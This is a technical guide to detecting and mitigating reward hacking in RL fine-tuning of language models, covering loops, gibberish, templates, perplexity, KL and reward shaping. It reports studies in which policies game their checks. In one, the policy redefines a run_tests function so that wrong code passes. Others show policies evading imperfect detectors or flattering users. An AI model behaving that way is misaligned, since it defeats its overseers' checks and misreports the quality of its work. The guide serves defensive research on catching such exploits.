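In the study by Macocco and colleagues, the type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency, compared with zero for perplexity. But many of the bad texts in that study were loops, which the ratio detects because they repeat words. It misses garbled text that doesn't repeat words, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", which has the maximum ratio of 1. The type-token ratio can therefore supplement perplexity but not replace it.

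All these measures depend on length. Common words recur in any long text, so a good essay has a lower type-token ratio than a good sentence. As with perplexity, the thresholds should come from reference outputs of similar length.

Chen and Wang's explicit loop detector requires a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row, with the repetitions covering at least 60 tokens in total. *ShortOPD* (2026) uses a test that needs less compute. It compares each of the last 512 tokens with the one p places earlier, for every p from 1 to 10. For the loop about the bus, p = 4 gives a match at all eight positions where a comparison is possible. The test works even if the length limit cuts the last copy short, but it can miss a repeated paragraph, because the paragraph's period is longer than ten tokens.

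### Outputs that never end

A policy stuck in a loop often fails to produce an end marker, so the share of outputs that hit the length limit is a useful warning that requires no text analysis. The absolute level means little, though. In *GlyphBench* (2026), successful RL reduced this share from 22.55 to 6.54 per cent at a limit of about 32,000 tokens. In one run by Luo and colleagues, about half of the outputs hit the limit while training was still going well.

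They trained small models by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model scores every token. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. With all three pairs of student and teacher, the outputs changed suddenly. Within about 30 steps, the share of outputs at the length limit rose to nearly 100 per cent, the share with highly repetitive endings rose from almost zero to between 30 and 60 per cent, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

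After the collapse, repeated tokens earned on average four to nine times as much reward as other tokens. The repeats were easy for the teacher to predict, as they are for any language model, and its log-probabilities rose more than the student's did. If a reward includes the text's probability under a frozen model, the policy may therefore exploit it by producing low-perplexity text, and many of the high-reward outputs may be loops.

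Some outputs hit the length limit only because the problem is hard. *ShortOPD* separates these from looping outputs by also tracking a "clean truncation rate", which counts the outputs that hit the limit without a severe loop at the end. If that rate rises, a higher limit may be enough.

### One template for every prompt

A template can pass every test described so far. "I must disclose that the soup was cold" is an ordinary sentence with no repeated phrase. It becomes suspicious only when the model answers an unrelated prompt with "I must disclose that the bus was late". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools for blocking loops have the same limitation, because they check for repeats only within the current text.

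The simplest check is to count how many outputs share the most common first three words, and then the most common last three, leaving out any that hit the length limit. For the small Qwen model whose responses nearly all began with "Unfortunately", checking the first word would be enough.

The inspector can find templates in the middle of an answer by measuring the overlap between answers to different prompts. The two sentences above each contain six 3-grams and share three of them ("I must disclose", "must disclose that" and "disclose that the"), so their overlap is 50 per cent. The inspector then averages the overlap over many pairs, once for the policy and once for the reference model. The prompts in each pair should differ because answers to the same prompt share a subject and will overlap anyway.

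*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared many such scores and recommends reporting three that give fairly different information:

- the compression ratio of all the outputs joined together
- Self-BLEU, which uses the translation measure BLEU to compare each output with the others
- self-repetition, which counts how many other outputs contain each of an output's 4-grams

The paper also recommends reporting the length of the texts, because a policy that merely writes longer answers can appear less varied.

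Texts can follow the same template while sharing almost no words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for frequent sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence, although the only word they share is "a". About 97 per cent of the film-review summaries written by OLMo-7B Instruct contained at least one frequent sequence of six parts of speech.

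Perplexity is particularly bad at finding these templates. Under early checkpoints of OLMo, text that matched a template had an average perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other six-word sequences. Both values are high because the sequences are so short. The model had learned the templates early in pretraining, and about three quarters of the templates in its outputs also occurred in a sample of its pretraining data. A high template rate is therefore a sign of reward hacking only if the reference model's rate is much lower.

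**Matching answers to prompts.** A policy can also ignore the prompt without repeating itself word for word. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. They split the variety of a policy's reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning Z over all prompts, and H(Z|X) is its entropy for a given prompt X. The difference between them is the *mutual information* I(X; Z), which measures how much you can tell from the reasoning about which prompt it belongs to. Policy entropy corresponds to H(Z|X), so it can stay high while the mutual information drops to zero.

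The test computes the probability of each piece of reasoning after every prompt in a batch, and counts how often the true prompt gives the highest value. If the policy ignores its prompts, this happens only by chance, or 1.56 per cent of the time with 64 prompts. In experiments that mostly used Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles, mathematics and agent tasks, the test score fell before the success rate did. One version of the score had a correlation of 0.39 with the success rate across runs, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. Because 0.39 is modest, the test is more useful as an early warning than as a measure of quality.

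Scoring eight outputs for each of 20 prompts against all 20 prompts takes 160 × 20 = 3,200 passes, which is few enough to run at a checkpoint. Ziegler's gibberish would score at chance because it was identical for every passage. But the misspelt summaries from Stiennon's team would probably pass, because a summary about a landlord clearly matches the post about a landlord. Phrase counts are needed to catch that kind of template.

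### Phrases that RL has made more common

Paech's team counted words and phrases in 2,000 stories by the model Gemma 3 12B and divided their frequencies by those in human text. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in the model's stories, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" left out) was 1,192 times as common. To find out what RL changed, the inspector should divide by the reference model's frequencies instead, since a model may have overused "Elara" before RL began.

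A well-known flaw of ratios is that rare phrases get the most extreme values. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found this when they compared Republican and Democratic speeches on abortion in the US Senate. The odds ratio was larger for "April" than for words like "baby". One of their remedies is to divide the log odds ratio by its standard error.

Their method counts every occurrence of a word, but here it is better to count the outputs that contain a phrase, so that one loop doesn't look like a habit. If a phrase is in a of the policy's N outputs and b of the reference model's N outputs, then

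δ = ln[(a + ½) / (N − a + ½)] − ln[(b + ½) / (N − b + ½)]

σ² ≈ 1/(a + ½) + 1/(N − a + ½) + 1/(b + ½) + 1/(N − b + ½)

and the score is z = δ/σ. The added halves prevent division by zero. The table uses invented counts from 1,600 outputs per model.

| Phrase | Policy | Reference | Ratio | δ | σ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I must disclose" | 120 | 10 | 12 | 2.51 | 0.32 | 7.8 |
| "marble staircase gleamed" | 3 | 0 | Infinite | 1.95 | 1.51 | 1.3 |
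| "one of the" | 330 | 300 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.3 |

Ranking by ratio puts the staircase first, based on only three outputs, while ranking by z puts "I must disclose" far ahead. The usual cut-off of 1.96 is too low when a script tests tens of thousands of phrases, because many would exceed it by chance. It is easier to read the 50 phrases with the highest z and check that each occurs under many different prompts.

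This count works better than a ready-made list of AI clichés. *SlopBench* (2026) scored sixteen classes of stock phrase, and six of them, including three of the best-known markers, never distinguished the models from human writers.

### Which measure suits which pattern

| Pattern | Perplexity under the base model | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token salad | High | Perplexity |
| A few stray symbols | Nearly normal | The least probable tokens |
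| Loop | Low, if it is long enough | Repeated 3-grams, compression ratio or a loop detector |
| Loop at the end of a good answer | Nearly normal | The same measures on the last few hundred tokens |
| Same output for every prompt | High or low | Overlap between answers to different prompts |
| Same opening or closing | Usually normal | Share of outputs with the same first or last words |
| Stock phrases | Usually normal | z-scores against the reference model |
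| Same grammar with different words | Normal or low | Part-of-speech sequences |
| Varied text that ignores the prompt | Usually normal | Matching answers to prompts |

### False alarms

Code, tables and lists often contain legitimate repetition. A file with 50 product records contains the same field names 50 times, so it has many repeated 3-grams and compresses well. But the names and prices change between records, so a detector that requires exact consecutive copies usually won't flag the file. It also won't flag most poems and songs, because other verses separate the copies of a refrain.

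Quotations can fall below the lower perplexity threshold. If the scoring model has memorised a famous speech, it predicts nearly every word, and a passage copied from the prompt is just as easy to predict. The repetition measures won't flag either, because neither contains a loop, and they can't show whether the policy was supposed to copy the passage.

*Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) found that mathematical text generally had lower perplexity than the other kinds it tested, under three different models, and derivations often reuse the same expressions from line to line. In Chen and Wang's tests, DRY, a popular sampling method that makes repeated sequences less probable, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. When users had asked for exact repetition, DRY cut the success rate from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. Adding a repetition penalty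 to the reward could do similar damage.

Each language needs its own thresholds. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a script that splits on spaces may treat a whole sentence as one word. Counting the scoring model's tokens avoids this. Compression ratios aren't comparable across languages, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. A switch of language in the middle of an answer can raise perplexity even if the user asked for a translation.

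Unusual phrases can also be harmless. The rare word sequences that Clark and colleagues found in recent models' text aren't gibberish, though readers may tire of them.

Finally, some models already loop before RL fine-tuning on the current reward. Chen and Wang gave the released Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models prompts that asked for structured text such as tables and dialogue. With the recommended sampling settings, Qwen looped until it hit the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs, and Llama did so in 54. At temperature 1 without truncated sampling, the counts were 24 and 0. A policy that loops on one in fifteen of these prompts may therefore be no worse than the model it started from.

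## Confirming an exploit and changing the run

A loop found at one checkpoint may have existed before the RL run, so it helps to take the same measurements from the first step onwards. Reward, policy entropy, KL divergence and perplexity are more informative together, because a change in any one of them can have several causes.

### Reading the four signals

The table gives invented values for a policy near the start of a run and for three states it might reach later. Entropy, KL and cross-entropy are in nats per token. The reference model is also the scoring model, so the cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL.

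| State of the policy | Entropy | KL | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | What to suspect if the reward is rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy start | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 | Real improvement, or an exploit in fluent text |
| Narrowing | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8.2 | Normal learning, or an early template |
| Gibberish | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1,100 | Nonsense that the reward overrates |
| Loop | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | A reward that favours long or predictable text |

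In the narrowing policy, entropy has fallen by 0.2 nats and KL has risen by the same amount, so the perplexity hasn't changed. Most successful runs narrow in a similar way. A researcher commenting on leogao's forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* says that entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training and fluctuates more than KL does. A sudden drop is therefore more suspicious than a slow decline. If the drop comes from a template, answers to different prompts will also overlap more than before.

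In the gibberish row, the policy gives its typical token a probability of 0.61, while the reference model gives it 0.0009, so the policy has learned particular strings. A policy with an entropy of 5.0 and a KL of 2.0 would produce the same perplexity, but it would be writing almost random tokens, which is more likely to come from a training fault than an exploit. A jump in perplexity while the reward stays flat or falls also suggests a fault or a collapse, as in the run that produced random numbers instead of 20-character summaries.

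The loop's KL is only 0.6 nats per token, but it adds up to 300 nats over a 500-token output. The gibberish totals only 156 nats over 24 tokens. A graph of KL per output would therefore show the loop as the bigger change.

All these averages can look healthy if only one output in a hundred contains an exploit. The inspector can also compute them for just the high-reward outputs, but selecting outputs by reward means the results are not the policy's true entropy and KL.

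### Checking quality independently

None of the four signals measures quality. The reward is supposed to, but the policy may be exploiting it. In the 2020 experiment that produced the misspelt summaries, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare summaries from each of their policies with human-written ones. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference for them fell, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

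Probability under a frozen model cannot replace a judge either. The same team took pairs of summaries, with both in a pair from the same model, and checked how often various measures picked the summary a labeller preferred. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Log-probability, 1.3B supervised model | Log-probability, 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B reward model |
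|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 58.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B after RL | 48.0% | 47.3% | 62.3% |

On the RL-trained model's summaries, log-probability did no better than chance. Length may be part of the reason, because log-probability was higher for the shorter summary in about 70 per cent of these pairs, while labellers slightly favoured the longer one. The 70 per cent figure suggests that the researchers used total log-probability rather than the average per token, which might have done better. The result means that a perplexity flag can't settle whether an output is bad. Perplexity may still separate gibberish from English, which these pairs didn't test because they were readable summaries from a policy that labellers liked.

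**Testing the reward.** To find out whether a suspicious feature earns reward, the inspector can add it to ordinary outputs, or remove it from flagged ones, and score both versions. Stiennon and colleagues did this by adding "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66 per cent of the time, and the larger one about 26 per cent. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the smaller model.

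People, or a strong language model that had no part in the training, can compare the policy's outputs with those of the reference model or an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a result below 40 per cent is good evidence that the policy has become worse. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor judge because it may share the first one's mistakes. If the reward comes from a program, the equivalent check is a more thorough set of tests that the policy never trained on.

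Judges often like long answers, and RL often makes answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicted the winner from which policies wrote the summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the win rate expected at equal length. This correction lowered their policies' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent for the larger policy.

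The inspector has confirmed an exploit if the feature raises the reward and independent judges don't prefer the outputs that contain it. If the judges do prefer them, the flag was probably a false alarm.

### How quality changes as KL grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the paper that leogao's post summarises, reports the classic measurements of over-optimisation. To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 per cent of these choices, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. They ran most of their RL experiments without a KL penalty.

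They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For RL, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. Since KL is the square of d, the policy loses its whole improvement at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the constants are. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.5 when KL is 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400 nats. For best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at 4 times the KL of the peak.

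Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came later. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

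RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. KL is an imperfect guide even within one method. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same hump without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods, which adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results. When the KL constraint was loose, quality peaked within the first quarter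 of a pass through the data. Gao's RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the formula's logarithm may not mean much.

Training loss and accuracy on preference pairs were of little use for finding the peak, because neither had much relation to the win rate for models of the same size. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in these runs, in which the reward climbs while other evaluations peak and then decline.

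Gao's set-up treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that human labels introduce when they don't match what people want. leogao suggests that this mismatch could account for most of the difficulty of specifying goals for AI systems. Real runs could therefore go wrong earlier than in Gao's curves, and a judge who shares the labellers' blind spots wouldn't notice.

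### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The easiest remedy is to use a checkpoint from before the decline. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this can work in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and several defences against reward hacking, and evaluated it ten times during one pass through the data. The table shows the policy's length-corrected win rate against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

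| Method | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping unusually high and low rewards | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward (Fu and colleagues' method) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Plain PPO produced one of the best models in the table, but further training made it much worse. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its performance on a separate test set, so it doesn't always have the highest score in the table.

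The choice of checkpoint has to be based on independent judgements, because the last checkpoint usually has the highest reward. With 256 test prompts, a win rate of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the highest win rate among ten checkpoints is probably inflated by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

Stopping early also loses anything useful the policy would have learned later. It doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, so resuming training from the earlier checkpoint with the same settings is likely to lead to the same exploit.

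### Raising the KL coefficient

A larger β should help most against gibberish, as the earlier example suggests. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward fell and the win rate rose.

Gao and colleagues found less benefit from a KL penalty. It let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold score at that KL. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. One explanation suggested in the forum discussion is that runs with a stronger penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps do something odd to the policy.

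A stronger penalty can also block useful learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this with programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO and a grader that called a function named run_tests. The policy could exploit the grader by defining its own version of run_tests that always passed. They counted an output as a hack if it did this and its solution was wrong. They trained the model under a system prompt about programming, then tested it under four different system prompts, two of which are shown here.

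| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, default prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 43.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a KL weight of 0.05 | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with Zhao and colleagues' penalty | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the hack, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under all four prompts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* would lead us to expect this, since a stronger penalty shrinks both the shortcut and the real improvement. How much improvement the penalty prevented is uncertain, because accuracy after unpenalised GRPO had a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points. Under the default prompt, unpenalised GRPO didn't improve accuracy at all.

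Zhao and colleagues' own method penalizes KL only on answers that the policy writes during training without the programming prompt. The policy can then change under the training prompt, as long as its default behaviour stays the same. This removed nearly all the hacking even under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes the policy less likely to try the hack, so RL has fewer chances to reinforce it. They didn't test the method on gibberish.

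If a policy reasons before answering, a larger β may also keep its written reasoning looking ordinary even when the answer contains a hack.

### Reshaping the reward

Limiting how much a very high score can earn makes extreme exploits less attractive. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference As Reward, replaces the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of an answer by the reference model to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that someone would prefer the policy's answer, so it can't exceed 1. By default, the researchers averaged this over ten reference answers, but one worked about as well.

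In the earlier example, the fluent sentence had a reward of 2 and the gibberish had a reward of 8. If the reference answer also scores 2, the formula changes these rewards to 0.5 and 0.998, which shrinks the gap from 6 to about 0.5. Because the gibberish is 120 nats less probable under the reference model, the value of β at which the two are equally probable falls from 0.05 to about 0.004, so the default of 0.04 would now be more than enough.

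Part of this effect is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty, because the method also shrinks small improvements. An improvement of 1 unit over the reference answer becomes 0.23, a reduction by a factor of about 4, compared with 12 for the gibberish, so the method shrinks large scores more. The ranking stays the same, because the logistic function always gives a higher score a higher value. The gibberish still earns the most reward, and a policy without a KL penalty could still learn to write it.

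Fu and colleagues chose a capped reward after noticing that models trained with plain PPO and several other methods began to hack the reward once it passed a threshold, about 6 in one set of runs. The estimated preference probability matched the judge's win rate fairly well up to 0.8, but above that the win rate dropped suddenly. An inspector can look for a similar turning point by plotting independent win rates against reward.

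This method kept quality high for longer than plain PPO, so the exact stopping point mattered less, but its best checkpoint was no better. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear if training goes on long enough. The benefit was also small with GRPO, which did not lead to reward hacking in their experiments.

### Retraining or correcting the reward model

If labellers compare the policy's new outputs, including the strange ones, a retrained reward model can learn to give the nonsense a low score. Ziegler's team found that this helped a lot with summaries and very little with style. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

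b · d · log k

In the earlier example, two rounds would raise the gain at 55 nats from about 1.5 to 2.5. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds, neither of which the paper tests. The formula must also fail for large k, since it would otherwise imply unlimited improvement. Retraining should help with errors on unfamiliar text, but not with ordinary noise in the labels.

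New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, but give each pair of answers y₁ and y₂ a weight:

w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [ρ(y₁|x) · ρ(y₂|x)]

Here π is the current policy and ρ is the starting model that wrote the answers. Pairs that the current policy would write more often get more weight, so the reward model should become more accurate on the kind of text the policy now produces. The researchers did this after every 100,000 training samples and replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest policy.

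On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO had a win rate of 62.9 per cent against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. Two corrections to PPO raised this to 73.6 per cent. The gain for a Qwen model on chatbot prompts was smaller, from 66.1 to 69.5 per cent. Changing β in ordinary PPO helped, but less than using both corrections.

The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. In a test with a single random seed, PPO scored 59.6 per cent, PPO with only the new KL reference scored 67.5, and the full method scored 71.7, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights would vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 and smoothed them further. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as probable counted at most about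 1.1 times as much as before.

Reweighting the old comparisons cannot add information they lack. If no labeller saw a row of exclamation marks, retraining still gives the model no basis for scoring one low. Reweighting also requires the starting model's probabilities for all the labelled answers, which may not be available for a public dataset.

### Penalising or dropping flagged outputs

Developers can act on the flags directly instead of changing the reward model. A *penalty* subtracts from the reward of each flagged output. *Screening* leaves flagged outputs out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

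Experiments with the run_tests loophole compared penalties and screening on the same Qwen3-4B model, with three runs for each variant. With no intervention, the policy discovered the loophole within about 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked 79 per cent of test problems. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9 per cent. Policies trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

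The remaining 0.9 per cent shows a weakness of screening. The detector flagged an output only if it replaced the test function and got the problem wrong. Outputs that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in the training data, so the model replaced the function more and more often.

Across the imperfect detectors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, policies trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties from an equally good detector. GRPO gives one reward to the whole output, so penalising a good answer by mistake discourages every token in it, while screening it out by mistake only removes it from training.

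Screening can also discard too many outputs. In one run, the detector removed more than half of them, and the hacks it missed then made up most of what the policy learned from.

For penalties, catching most of the hacks seemed to matter more than avoiding false alarms. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. Penalties based on its judgments still protected against hacking, though the model solved considerably fewer problems. When the judge was used for screening instead, the model learned the hack in two of three runs.

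The penalty has to be large enough that hacking earns less on average than failing honestly. In these experiments, an answer in the right format earned 0.5 and a correct one earned 3 more, so an undetected hack earned 3.5. The penalty was 3, so a detected hack still earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If a detector catches 90 per cent of hacks, the average hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which is more than an honest failure earns. In one run with such a detector, the model learned to hack.

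More generally, suppose that a detector flags a share c of hacks and a share f of honest answers, and that a hack earns A more than an honest answer before any penalty. The hack stops paying when the penalty is larger than

A / (c − f)

If the detector above also flags 10 per cent of honest answers, the penalty must exceed 3 / 0.8 = 3.75. With a perplexity threshold that catches 80 per cent of gibberish and flags 1 per cent of clean outputs, the penalty must exceed 7.6 to offset an advantage of 6 units.

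### Putting perplexity into the reward

Once a detector affects training, the policy learns to satisfy the detector as well as the original reward. An output that gets a high reward and avoids the flag is reinforced, whether it is honest or a hack that the detector misses. In the coding experiments, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during the runs in which the policy learned to hack. In one of those runs, answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few hacking runs to be sure that training against the detectors caused the decline.

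Perplexity would be especially easy to game. Suppose developers subtract the average negative log-probability per token from the reward. The ten-token nonsense phrase from the earlier example averages 4 nats when it occurs once and 0.32 nats when it occurs 20 times, so repeating it would raise the reward by 3.68. A penalty meant to prevent gibberish would therefore encourage repetition. Luo's team saw something similar when the reward included a teacher model's log-probabilities.

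Subtracting the total instead of the average fixes that problem but gives the policy a strong incentive to write too little. At 2.1 nats per token, cutting an answer from 100 tokens to 50 reduces the penalty by 105 nats. When the reference model does the scoring, this version is the KL penalty without its entropy bonus, so nothing in it discourages the policy from settling on a few short, predictable outputs. An ordinary KL penalty is usually better.

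A filter that only discards outputs above a fixed perplexity is less risky, because it gives no extra reward for perplexity far below the threshold. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) used one while training models to recognise which tasks they can do. The model invented tasks and judged each one eight times as feasible or infeasible, and the reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. Spot checks showed that the model was learning to write tasks that were too simple or too complicated, with certain keywords that made agreement easy. The researchers then removed tasks that had high perplexity under the base model, were too similar to earlier ones, or contained particular keywords.

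Over 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on its own feasibility judgements rose from 33.6 to 43.0 per cent. The training used all three filters, so the gain doesn't show how much the perplexity filter contributed. An upper limit on perplexity would not remove a simple task with a convenient keyword, because such a task is easy to predict.

Filtering training outputs on a measure makes that measure less reliable at later checkpoints. If training has discarded every output with a perplexity above 20, finding few such outputs at the next checkpoint is weak evidence that the exploit is gone. To find out whether the change worked, the inspector needs at least one measure that has never influenced training, such as blind ratings or phrase counts.

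## Fluent exploits that pass the check

Text can look natural even when the reward is badly wrong. In a run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy then wrote sexually explicit text in ordinary English.

A perplexity check would probably have found nothing. The team had trained the reference model on novels, where explicit scenes aren't especially rare. The project's sentiment runs aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens. If the faulty run stayed near that figure and its entropy did not rise, its cross-entropy rose by at most about 0.42 nats per token, and its perplexity by a factor of at most about 1.5. Perplexity can easily differ by more than that between two ordinary prompts. To catch such bugs sooner, the researchers suggested letting any labeller halt training, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line by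 pulling a cord.

### Why a fluent exploit barely changes perplexity

Perplexity scores each token given the ones before it, so a decision that shapes the whole output may affect the score only once. Suppose that the reference model praises the user's idea in 2 per cent of its answers. The policy writes exactly like the reference model in those answers, but it does so every time. Its KL divergence is then log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats per output. In general, a policy that produces only those reference outputs with a certain feature has

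KL = log(1/p)

where p is the share of reference outputs with that feature. The table uses invented values of p. The largest possible rise in perplexity assumes that the policy's entropy per token is no higher than the reference model's.

| Feature | p | KL (nats) | Tokens | Largest rise in perplexity | Penalty at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually long answer | 5% | 3.0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.12 |
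| Praise for the user's idea | 2% | 3.9 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.16 |
| Code that replaces the test function | 0.01% | 9.2 | 300 | 3.1% | 0.37 |

By comparison, the 24-token gibberish in the earlier example had about 150 times the perplexity of the fluent sentence. No sensible threshold would detect a rise of 3 per cent. The KL penalties are also small compared with a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests, so they wouldn't prevent any of these exploits if they earned that reward.

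### Copied sentences

The summarisation policy in the 2019 experiments mostly learned to copy. After training with 60,000 comparisons, it copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. It copied selectively. About 28 per cent of its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2 per cent did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

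Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. They slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences.

It isn't obvious that this counts as reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues point out that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 6 from each for the starting model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. However, accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. If so, the policy was exploiting a shortcut in the labelling.

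These sentences are copied from the prompt, so they would have low perplexity under the base model. A script can measure copying directly by counting how many of the output's sentences also occur in the prompt.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied fluent exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on preferences from WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped outputs by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

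They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length:

1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by language models.

| Dataset | Tokens before RL | Tokens after RL | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
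| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The judges may have preferred long answers too, but that can't fully explain the win rates. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's.

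Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may have led the policy to pad answers with description instead of repetition, which would have raised the KL divergence. Without the penalty, win rates for policies rewarded only for length fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. If this explanation is right, a KL penalty can turn an exploit that a loop detector would catch into one that reads well.

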